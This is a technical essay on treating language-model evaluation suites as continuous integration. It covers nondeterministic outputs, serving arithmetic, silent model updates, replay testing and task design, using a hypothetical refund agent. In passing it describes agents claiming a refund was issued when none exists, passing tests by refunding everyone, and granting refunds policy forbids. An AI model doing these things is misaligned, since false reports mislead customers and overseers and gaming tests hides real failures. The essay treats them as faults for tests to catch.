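# Evals as continuous integration: testing language-model behaviour that varies from run to run

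## What continuous integration assumes and what language models change

In continuous integration (CI), programmers merge their changes into one shared version of a program at least once a day, and a server runs automated checks that each change passes or fails. Teams that build products on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write replies to prompts, have adopted this routine. They assemble a collection of automatically graded tasks, called an evaluation suite or "evals", run it whenever they change the product, and hold back changes that score badly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommends running such suites on each change and each model upgrade, and says their upkeep should be "as routine as maintaining unit tests".

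The routine is easy to copy, but a pass is harder to interpret when the same prompt can produce different replies, many different replies can be right, and every run costs money.

### How a change gets in

Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024), an updated version of an article he first wrote in 2001, follows a single change through the process. A programmer copies the current shared version of the code, the mainline, to a local machine, edits the code and its tests, and runs all the tests. The programmer then fetches whatever colleagues have merged in the meantime, runs the tests again and pushes the change to the mainline. The push triggers the CI server, which builds the program (turns the source code into something that runs) in a separate environment and repeats the tests there. If they fail, the team usually removes the change at once so that everyone else can keep working.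 Some teams are stricter and keep each change on a separate branch until the tests have passed. Either way, the team needs a merge rule, a stated condition that the test results must meet before it accepts a change.

In ordinary software, a change can be merged only if every test passes. As Fowler puts it, "99.9% green is still red". Each push gets its own build, so developers can trace a failure to the push that caused it and usually have only a few hours of work to search through.

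Many of these tests are unit tests, which run one small piece of the program on a fixed input. Computer Things' newsletter essay *Oracle Testing* (2020) divides the test `assert mult(2,3) == 6` into an example of the program running and an expected value to compare with the output. The expected value, 6, is a very simple test oracle, which is what testers call anything they use to judge whether an output is correct. Because oracles can be wrong, Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines an oracle more loosely, as a tool that helps someone decide whether the program passed. An oracle can lead to a miss, where a faulty program passes, or to a false alarm, where a sound one fails.

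A regression is a change that makes a program worse at something it did before, and a regression test is a test that a team keeps running to catch such changes. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another when the code hasn't changed. Flaky tests are common enough in large projects that researchers have measured how often they occur.

### A refund agent and its tests

An online shop might use a language model to answer customers who want refunds. The model can use tools to look up an order, read the refund policy, verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of up to $100, send a confirmation, or hand the case to a person. A model that acts through tools over several steps is called an agent. The software that passes messages to the model and carries out its tool calls is called the agent harness.

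In one task in the shop's evaluation suite, a customer might write that headphones bought for $60 arrived broken. The order is 12 days old, and the policy allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days. The agent succeeds if the payments database ends up with exactly one refund of $60, the ticket is closed, and the customer has received a correct explanation. A trial is one attempt at the task. Its transcript is the full record of the attempt, including every message, tool call and intermediate step. The pass rate is the share of trials that succeed.

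A grader decides whether a trial succeeded. It can be code, another model or a person, and one task can have more than one. Anthropic sketches a refund task with several graders. Code checks that the database shows the refund and that the agent verified the customer's identity, a limit of ten turns applies, and a model grades the conversation against a written rubric that includes items such as empathy for the customer's frustration. The database check matters because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" when no refund exists. The evaluation harness, which is separate from the agent harness, starts the trials, records them, applies the graders and adds up the results. The score reflects both the model and the agent harness, so a poor agent harness can give a good model a low score.

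### Four assumptions behind a green result

When an ordinary program passes all its tests, a team merges the change with some confidence. That confidence rests on four assumptions, each of which is less reliable for a language model.

Continuous integration assumes that a repeated run gives the same result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how far coding agents are from this. They tested three models in two agent harnesses at two temperature settings (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word), running every combination ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 in theory removes chance, but at that setting one model still solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

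Variation of that kind breaks the short merge rule. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 98% of trials on each of 50 tasks, and the trials are independent. The chance that one run of the full suite passes is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%. A team that required every task to pass would block nearly two in three harmless changes. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which regression cases to run, therefore looks for regressions in groups of related cases and does not treat one failed case as proof of a regression.

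A unit test also needs an oracle, which means somebody must know the right answer in advance and be able to write it down. Commey (2026) points out in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital" are both right, but a string comparison accepts only one of them. Often nobody has defined the right answer precisely enough to test against. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many applications specify behaviour only in terms such as "helpful" or "unbiased". Even a carefully written expectation can be wrong. Anthropic reports that in a simulated flight-booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader recorded a failure.

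CI also depends on cheap runs. Fowler asks teams to keep the build to about ten minutes, because every programmer waits for it several times a day, and hardly mentions the price of computing. With agents, price can limit what a team tests at all. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in a pass rate, at customary error rates, takes about 100 trials per scenario. Fifty scenarios then need 5,000 trials, and at $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, a single check costs $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments, which included a customer-support scenario, were far cheaper, at $227 for 7,605 trials, or about three cents each. At that rate, the same check would cost around $150. Because prices vary so widely, a team has to estimate the cost of testing its own agent.

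The last assumption is that a change affects mainly what it touches. This is never quite true of software, but it is true enough that programmers can usually guess which tests a change puts at risk. The effects of changing a prompt are much harder to guess. Commey added a few generic rules to the end of the prompts for a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and ran 30 cases each of several kinds of work. With the rules, the model passed 22 cases of extracting data in a strict format, up from 4, but only 9 cases of answering questions from supplied documents with citations, down from 26. The same rules slightly raised the citation score of another small model, Llama 3 8B, from 19 to 22. A fall of 17 cases in 30 is well beyond what chance in the sample would explain, but the study used template-based cases, two small models and one trial per case, so it demonstrates that such effects can happen without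 indicating how often they happen elsewhere.

A sentence added to make the refund agent's replies friendlier may also make the agent more likely to grant refunds that the policy forbids. Commey notes that providers sometimes update a model without giving it a new version number, so a score can fall even when the team has changed nothing. More kinds of events should therefore trigger the test suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new provider or model versions, edits to prompt templates, changes to how the system retrieves documents, and major updates to the documents themselves. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, go further and treat any new model, setting or prompt as creating a new system to test.

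### Older programs with the same troubles

Software engineers faced these problems before language models existed. Microsoft's documentation page *Program non-determinism* says that most software is not deterministic and illustrates why with a few lines of code in which two tasks run at the same time. One sets a variable to 1, the other sets it to 2, and the final value depends on which finishes last. Such concurrency is common in servers and operating systems. Carnegie Mellon University's slides *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016), which predate ChatGPT by six years, list assumptions that many developers make about tests, including that they can control the inputs, that the system behaves deterministically and that the oracle allows only one outcome.

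The problem of the missing oracle is older still. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle or if its correct output is too hard to work out in practice. Simulations are an example. People write a program to forecast the weather or the load on a bridge because they do not know the answer, so they cannot put it into a test. One workaround Weyuker discussed is the pseudo-oracle, a second program that other people write independently to the same specification. If the two programs' outputs disagree, at least one is wrong.

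Search engines pose a similar problem, since no one can write down the correct ranking of a billion pages. Testers instead check relations between outputs. For example, a search with an extra restriction should not return more results than the same search without it. This is called metamorphic testing, and Bhardwaj lists compilers, databases and search engines among its uses before language models. Fowler describes teams that handle slow tests by splitting their test suite into a fast stage for every push and a slower one that may take a couple of hours and runs when it can. Engineers of earlier machine-learning systems also knew that changing one input could shift the weight a model gave to all the others.

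Classical testing, however, mostly got rid of varying results. Fowler's *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests* (2011) states this view most plainly. Fowler considers a test useless if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no noticeable change in code or environment, because nobody can tell from a failure whether there is a bug. Unreliable tests also lead people to ignore reliable ones. If 10 tests in a suite of 100 are unreliable, people first check whether a failure came from one of those 10, but after a while they stop checking and ignore failures in the other 90 too. Fowler advises moving unreliable tests into quarantine at once, limiting how many are there (to eight, say) or how long they stay (a week, say), and then removing the cause. The usual causes are tests that leave data behind for one another, slow replies that a test does not wait for properly, remote services, the system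 clock, and resources such as database connections that the program fails to release.

Most of this applies unchanged to the refund agent. The team can give every trial a fresh database and freeze the clock so that the order is always 12 days old. It can replace the payment service with a test double, a stand-in that returns controlled replies. Replacing the language model in the same way would make the tests repeatable again, but they would no longer test whether the agent handles refunds well.

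Fowler acknowledges in a footnote that some tests, such as performance tests, naturally return a different number each time, and he distinguishes them from regression tests. With an evaluation suite in CI, the team wants to use it as a regression test even though its result varies like a performance measurement.

Researchers differ in emphasis on how new this variation is. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) accept that concurrency and outside services made older programs vary too, but argue that engineers could usually control that variation, for example with synchronisation or retries. Dobslaw and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model is built and to its sensitivity to settings and wording.

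### Three positions on the analogy

Much guidance for practitioners treats evals as tests that use a score threshold instead of an exact expected value. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* states that "Evals are tests for your AI features" and that existing testing expertise carries over directly. Its companion guide, *Run evaluations*, uses rule-based checks on 10 to 30 fixed inputs as unit tests, which must all pass before every merge. About 30 further cases, graded by a language model, must all pass too. A regression suite of around 1,000 inputs runs before major releases. These inputs should stay fixed, according to the guide, so that when the score drops, "you're certain that your code is broken". In SitePoint's *Testing AI Agents*, graders score each quality between 0 and 1, and the test passes if the score reaches the threshold.

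An ordinary test asserts f(x) = y, meaning that the program returns y for input x. Bhardwaj replaces this with P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ, meaning that the output for x has the required property φ with probability at least θ. A regression is then a fall in the pass rate by more than a tolerated margin δ, rather than any difference in output. In symbols, p_new < p_base − δ, where p_base is the pass rate of the earlier version. Because we can't observe these probabilities directly, a verdict needs many trials. It can be pass, fail or inconclusive, which means there are not yet enough trials to tell a real decline from noise. On this view, flakiness is a property of the system that tests must measure rather than try to suppress. Statistical merge rules have a precedent in ease.ml/ci, the first CI system for machine-learning models.

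Ma and colleagues propose dividing the application into three layers and testing each by its own methods. The layers are a shell of ordinary code (interfaces, tool calls, retries), a middle layer that assembles prompts and tracks the conversation, and the model itself. The shell is still tested with unit, integration and load tests. Tests of the middle layer have the same aims as classical tests, but they check whether the actual output means the same as the expected output, not whether the two are equal. The model requires probabilistic evaluation, along with methods from AI safety and language processing that classical testing never had. Practitioners make similar distinctions. SitePoint, for example, reserves traditional unit tests for the deterministic parts of an agent.

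The positions overlap, but they can lead a team to handle the same result differently. Suppose the shop requires a 95% pass rate, and the refund agent passes 93 of 100 trials after a prompt edit. Under a plain threshold, the change fails. Under Bhardwaj's scheme, the result is inconclusive because the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%, so the team has to run more trials or accept that it does not know whether the change meets the requirement. Under Ma and colleagues' division, the team would first read the seven failed transcripts. If one shows that the shell sent the payment service an amount in the wrong format, that is an ordinary bug, and one such failure is enough to block the merge.

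## Why the same input gives different outputs, and which variation can be removed

A developer who finds a failed refund transcript will want to reproduce the failure, but the second run may pass. The developer may then be unable to tell whether the failure came from a real defect, an unlucky choice of words, the environment, or a mixture of these (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*).

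The refund agent's outputs vary for four reasons. The model chooses its words partly at random. The server's arithmetic changes slightly with how busy it is. The tools, the clock and the simulated customer can behave differently from one trial to the next. The provider may also have changed the model without changing its name. A team can remove some of this variation with little effort, some only with considerable effort, and some only for a while.

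### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The probability of token i, with score yᵢ, is

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose the refund agent is about to write either "approve", with a score of 2, or "escalate", with a score of 1, and no other token has a real chance. At temperature 1 it writes "approve" 73% of the time, at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.1 practically always. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

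A developer can set the temperature to 0 with one line of code, or can fix the seed from which the software generates its random numbers, so that the same draws come up again. This makes the test less realistic, because customers may get the agent at a different setting from the one the team tested. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore ran GPT-5 three times on the same job to see how much it varied. The model's success rate stayed close to 96%, but for 10 of the 43 requirements the number of valid test cases it wrote differed between runs.

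Replies differ even when the temperature is 0 and the seed is fixed. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, used these settings to put the same multiple-choice questions ten times to five models, including GPT-4o, that are now old. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o never produced identical text in all ten runs, and it picked the same option every time on only half of the questions. On 250 logic puzzles, it picked the same option every time on 99.6% but used identical wording on only 36.8%. A test that compares whole texts would therefore fail far more often than one that compares only the extracted answers.

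Accuracy on some tasks differed by as much as 15% between the best and worst runs. Atil and colleagues also report a gap of up to 70% between two composite scores, one using the best of the ten answers to each question and the other using the worst, so no single run scored that high or that low.

The researchers could only guess at the cause because other companies ran the servers. But when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines, without the usual speed optimisations, its output was the same every time. This suggested that the variation came from how companies serve the models.

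### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

The scores come from long sums, and a computer's result for a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Floating-point numbers, the format used for this arithmetic, keep a limited number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times. Adding them from right to left gives 1010, because 4 + 4 is 8 and 1008 rounds to 1010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

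The order can change even when the request is identical, because servers process requests in batches to keep their graphics processors (GPUs) busy, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in its batch, the GPU splits it between two processing units, which compute a + b and c + d separately, and then adds the results, giving (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four rows, there are enough to keep both units busy without splitting any, so each row is added from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. With the numbers 1000, 10, 4 and 4, and rounding each sum to three significant digits, the first order gives 1020 and the second gives 1010.

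Thinking Machines Lab argues that the same input gets different replies because the other requests sent to the server differ, and that the popular explanation, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same replies. A single user neither sees nor controls the other requests, so to that user the replies vary at random.

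A difference in the last digits matters only when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score. It can then reverse their order, and because each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the text may change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, which all began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

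*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The paper compares replies from a server under load with replies generated one at a time. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first mismatch. After it, most pairs differed again almost at once.

Different text often leads to the same answer, though. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Qwen's accuracy barely moved, from 93.7% to 94.0%, because some answers became right while others became wrong. Load alone can therefore switch a few tasks in an evaluation suite between pass and fail while leaving the pass rate almost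 unchanged. Load may affect an agent more than a model solving school problems, since one different word early in a conversation can lead to a different tool call.

### What repeatable serving costs

Making the order of additions independent of the batch removes this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that each always splits a sum in the same way, and all 1,000 Feynman replies were then identical. This slows the server, because no single way of splitting is fastest for every batch size. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for serving models, now have deterministic modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode.

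Several groups looked for faster methods in 2026. Gond and colleagues noticed that one request needing repeatable output slows down every other request in its batch. Their system generates all replies at full speed. Only for requests that need repeatable output, it rechecks blocks of tokens using a fixed order of additions and regenerates the text from the point where the results differ. They give continuous integration and evaluation as examples of such requests. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast operations but process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to a constant size with dummy entries. Xin and colleagues also keep most of the fast operations. A server normally chooses among several versions of an operation based on the batch, and their system, Detent, fixes in advance the few values that determine this choice.

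| Measurements by | What they measured | Ordinary serving | Repeatable serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU | 26 s | 55 s at first, 42 s after improvements |
| Gond and colleagues | Output for 11 simultaneous requests, one of which had to be repeatable | 931 tokens/s | About 415 tokens/s with fixed-order operations |
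| Zhao and colleagues | One step of writing for a batch of 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms with fixed-order operations, 32.6 ms with padding |
| Xin and colleagues | Relative time per token in SGLang and vLLM | 1 | 1.67 to 10.3 in the built-in modes, 1.04 to 1.17 with Detent |

The rows come from different models, machines and workloads, so only figures within the same row are comparable. The overhead of repeatability now looks modest for a team that can tune its server, at 4% to 17% for Detent. Tuning matters because settings that Xin and colleagues chose for one kind of traffic made the server up to four times slower on another.

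These guarantees also hold only within one installation. Zhao and colleagues do not promise the same output on different hardware or with different versions of the GPU software. According to *Vosti* (2026), making the arithmetic repeatable is not enough if the server's scheduler or cache gives it different inputs. Only whoever runs the server can make these changes. If the shop runs an open-weight model itself, it can switch on a deterministic mode, but if it calls a commercial model, it depends on what the provider offers.

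### Tools, clocks and simulated customers

An agent's behaviour also varies because its environment changes between runs. Using a fresh database, a frozen clock and a stand-in for the payment service, as in traditional software testing, removes this variation, but these replacements need maintenance. If the stand-in still returns last year's error messages, an agent can pass the test and fail with the real service.

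The suite may also use a second language model to play the customer and answer the agent's questions. This model's replies vary with its own random choices and the load on its server, as do the grades if a model grades the conversation. The team can replace the simulated customer with a fixed script, but the script won't include answers to questions its writer did not foresee.

Small instabilities build up over a long task. Atil and colleagues calculate that if a dialogue system depends on four decisions, each 95% stable, it behaves as expected only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Agents that work on software projects often take more than 40 steps, according to Huo and colleagues.

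A team can record a real run and play it back instead of building every stand-in by hand. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent at each point where a rerun could diverge: each model call, each tool call and each decision about which step comes next. Chawla and Koul call these points boundaries. Each time the agent crosses one, the tool stores the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers the crossings, so the second call to the model has its own record.

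In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model, and only the code between the boundaries runs. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live with new code, while the rest return their recorded output.

Chawla and Koul tested the tool on six incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order identifier. In the shop's case, a customer with order number 4127 would receive $4,127 for the headphones instead of $60. The fix is a cap in the refund tool, such as the shop's limit of $100. A cut-point test takes the model's request for the oversized refund from the record, runs the new refund tool live and checks that it refuses. If the test took everything from the record, the refund tool would never run, and the test would show the same bad refund even after the code was fixed.

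In all six incidents, the cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed both the fixed code and harmless edits. Tests that took everything from the record failed all three versions. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. The cut-point tests caught 51 of them. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them, and the remaining 31 affected only details that the tests ignore on purpose. None of the missed changes would have let the recorded accident happen again, but one recording exercises only one path through the code.

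Full replay also gave identical results in 20 repetitions, but the model in all six agents was a simulation that always returned the same reply. The repetitions confirm that the playback mechanism works, but they don't test how well the tool handles a live provider.

Replay takes very little computing, since one pass over the six incidents took less than four milliseconds. Developers have to mark every boundary, though, because an unmarked call to a model or a clock runs live without warning. If new code crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than before, the replay stops with an error and the team has to make a new recording. Recordings of real conversations also contain customers' data, which the tool can strip out before saving the recording.

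### A model that changes behind its name

None of these measures helps if the provider replaces the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 1,000 questions that asked whether a number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. It also called nearly every number composite, and since half of them were, giving that answer every time would score about 50%. Over the same months, GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

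Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five GPT-3.5 models and treated each move from one model to another as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of cases. One of these updates automatically reached everyone who used the general name gpt-3.5-turbo. On a set of online comments, it lowered the accuracy of a plain instruction from 76.7% to 67.1% but raised that of a prompt with two examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. Even updates that improved overall accuracy almost always turned at least one right answer into a wrong one.

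Silent changes still happen with newer models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that the behaviour of ChatGPT-5 changed sharply between mid-August and early October 2025, although the researchers reached it through the same interface. Kaplan (2026) explains in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the researchers had used a model name that the provider can point at updated versions.

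*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a more recent case, from a chat service. The researchers asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5 every day for its knowledge cutoff date. On six days in September 2026 it gave a different date from usual, and its answers to their other prompts changed on exactly those days. A model's description of itself is weak evidence on its own, but the matching changes suggest that the service was running a different model or configuration under the same name.

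Two samples from an unchanged model can also differ, so a difference between two dates does not prove that the model was updated. Kaplan therefore recommends first running a "null test", which compares the model with itself. Kaplan notes that the versions in the 2023 ChatGPT comparison gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked the same question again.

The usual protection is to pin a dated release, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which is meant to stay the same. A pin works only as long as the provider keeps that release running. OpenAI's current policy gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may be retired with about two weeks' notice. Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. GPT-5's dated release got six months' notice and shuts down on 11 December 2026. The remaining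 releases of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months' notice on 14 October 2026 and shut down on 14 January 2027. Evaluation tools can be shut down too. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its own Evals service on 30 November.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and says cloud platforms may have different retirement dates. Requests to a model fail after its retirement date.

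Pinning a model version therefore lets the team know in advance when the model will change. During the notice period, the team can run the old and new models side by side, as OpenAI advises, and adjust its prompts before customers see any difference. The provider's serving software can still change under a pinned model, and in 2025 a compiler bug in Anthropic's serving software degraded some replies.

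### The case for and against repeatable runs

If the shop fixes the seed, makes the server deterministic, freezes the tools and pins the model, every test gives the same result each time, and the rule that all tests must pass looks usable again.

But a repeatable run is one draw from the replies the agent might give, and repeating it adds no information about the others. Say the agent mishandles the broken-headphones ticket in one conversation out of five. With a fixed seed, the test has an 80% chance of landing on a good conversation. It then passes on every build, while one in five customers with the same problem gets the wrong outcome.

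Luck also remains in any comparison between versions. Even a small edit to the prompt slightly changes the model's token scores, and the replies diverge from the first token that differs. If a harmless edit makes every task's result an independent new draw, an agent with a 98% success rate on each of 50 tasks has only a 36% chance of passing them all. A deterministic server only ensures that rerunning the same version produces the same result.

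Customers also do not use the exact words of the test. In the toxicity experiments, Ma and colleagues moved an instruction from before the text to after it without changing its wording. With one model at temperature 0, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.8% on online comments and rose from 63.8% to 79.3% on discussions among programmers. Repeating the test with the instruction in only one position would not have shown a team how accurate the model was with it in the other.

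Replaying recorded model calls also can't test a change to the prompt or the model, because the recorded replies came from the old ones. If the shop rewrites the prompt to make the agent friendlier, the test still gets the old reply and passes, whatever the new prompt would have produced.

People who work on deterministic serving can accept all of this and still have a good argument, because their main concern is finding bugs. Thinking Machines Lab objects to dismissing small numerical differences on the grounds that models are random anyway, since a difference may come from a real fault. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that appear only with certain batches, which are very hard to find if nobody can reproduce them. Once a failure repeats reliably, a developer can change one thing at a time until it disappears. If the recorded replies, the clock and the data have not changed since yesterday,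 a test that has started to fail points to the shop's own code.

For the refund agent, this suggests two kinds of test. The cap on refunds is ordinary code, so the oversized refund belongs in a replay test that every change must pass. Recognising damaged headphones from a customer's own description depends on the model, so the team has to test it in live trials, running them more than once and wording the complaint in different ways.

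## Choosing the tasks and judging what they cover

Live trials cost money, so the shop cannot test everything a customer might write. It has to choose a limited number of tasks and then find out what they leave untested.

### Writing the first tasks

Anthropic suggests starting an evaluation suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Teams often put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds of tasks. A small suite is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which are easier to detect. As the agent matures, the suite needs more tasks, or harder ones, to detect smaller effects.

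The first tasks can come from the checks that developers already make by hand before each release. Once the product has users, the team can add tasks from the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the failures that hurt customers most. Complaints reveal some kinds of failure more than others, though. Customers will write in when a shop's support agent wrongly refuses a refund, but probably won't when it wrongly grants one, so the shop has to look for those cases in its payment records. Because the tasks come from failures, the pass rate on them does not estimate how many customers the agent serves well.

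Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an attempt. The experts should also be able to do the task themselves. Suppose a customer writes that some headphones "crackle sometimes". One support manager might count that as damage and another might not, so the agent's score would depend partly on which of them wrote the task. The shop can make its policy more precise, or it can change the task so that the agent succeeds by asking for details or handing the case to a person. If the shop deleted every such task instead, the eval would cover only the easy cases.

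The task description also has to mention everything the grader checks. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs done from the command line, required the agent to write a script but didn't say where to save it. The tests checked only one location, so an agent could fail without making a mistake. If a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, Anthropic first suspects that the task is faulty, rather than that the model can't do it.

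A reference solution, which is an answer known to be right, helps to catch such faults. The team runs it through the graders before any agent tries the task. For the broken headphones, it would include the identity check, a single refund of $60, the confirmation and the closed ticket. If the graders reject it, something is wrong with the task or the graders.

### Cases where the agent should hold back

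If all the shop's tasks describe customers who deserve a refund, an agent that refunds everybody gets a perfect score. Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude chat app. Testing only whether the model searches when it should could produce a model that searches for almost everything. The team included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

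The shop can build a balanced set by starting from one case and changing one fact at a time.

| Case | Right outcome |
|---|---|
| Broken headphones, $60, bought 12 days ago | Refund of $60 |
| The same, but bought 31 days ago | Refusal, with the reason |
| The same, but the headphones work | Refusal, with the reason |
| The same, but the price was $140 | Handover to a person, because the agent's limit is $100 |
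| The same, but the customer fails the identity check | No refund |

An agent that always issues a refund now passes one task in five.

Testers of language software used a similar method before chatbots became common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a way of planning tests for programs such as those that judge whether a review is positive. The tester draws a grid with a row for each ability the program needs, such as understanding negation, and a column for each of three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test changes something relevant and checks that the output moves in the expected direction. For the refund agent, misspelling "headphones" makes an invariance test, and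 moving the purchase date back to 31 days ago makes a directional one. In the paper's user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. Empty cells in the grid show where tests are missing, but only for abilities the tester listed.

Dobslaw and colleagues likewise recommend varying the wording and the meaning of inputs. They apply this to the developer's prompt template as well as the customer's message, because a prompt is both an input to the model and part of the software under test.

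### Capability suites and regression suites

Suppose the shop wants the agent to handle orders in which only some of the items are damaged. It writes 20 tasks of this kind, and the agent succeeds in 30% of trials. Anthropic calls such a collection a capability suite. Developers track its pass rate, which starts low, to see whether their work is helping. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means something has probably broken. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs the two kinds separately.

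When the agent becomes good at a capability task, the task can "graduate" to the regression suite. The team should run enough trials before deciding, because an agent that succeeds at a task 60% of the time still passes three trials in a row 22% of the time (0.6³). If the team promoted the task on that evidence, the agent would later fail it in about four trials out of ten without having changed.

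A capability suite eventually becomes saturated, meaning that the agent passes every solvable task. The suite then can't measure further improvement. Even before that point, large gains look small. If a new model halves the refund agent's failure rate from 4% to 2%, the score rises only from 96% to 98%. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests asked for code in a single step, but the model had improved mainly on longer, more complex work. The company built new agent tests, which showed the progress much more clearly.

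Saturation can hide losses as well. If every regression task is easy, a weaker model may pass them all while customers with complicated orders get worse service. A shop that keeps some tasks the model passes, say, 70% of the time can still detect both gains and losses, as long as it compares pass rates and doesn't expect every trial to pass.

### Why code coverage does not carry over

Programmers often judge a test suite by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of the program's branches, such as the "yes" and "no" sides of an if-statement, that run during the tests. Code that never runs in a test could contain bugs that the tests can't catch.

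Many of the refund agent's decisions, such as whether crackling headphones count as damaged, depend on the prompt and on the numbers the model learned in training rather than on the agent's code. The software that runs the model performs much the same multiplications whatever the customer writes, so a single conversation runs nearly all of its code. Huo and colleagues write that line and branch coverage also miss differences between agent runs, such as which tools the agent chose, how it reasoned and what it kept in memory. They find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Teams rely on their own judgement, for example by picking edge cases from knowledge of the field or grouping similar queries.

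Coverage still works for the ordinary code around the model. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured it in ten widely used open-source agents, focusing on the code that depends on the model's output, such as the lines that read a tool's name and arguments from a reply. This code made up 22% of all lines on average but 32% of the branches. The projects' own tests ran 44% of these lines, ranging from 5% in one project to 93% in another. Coverage was generally better where the model's output had a fixed format or few possible values. They then built a tool that generates tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

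Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the model itself. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons, or small computing units, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The measure treats neurons like lines of code, although a network does not store each rule in its own neuron.

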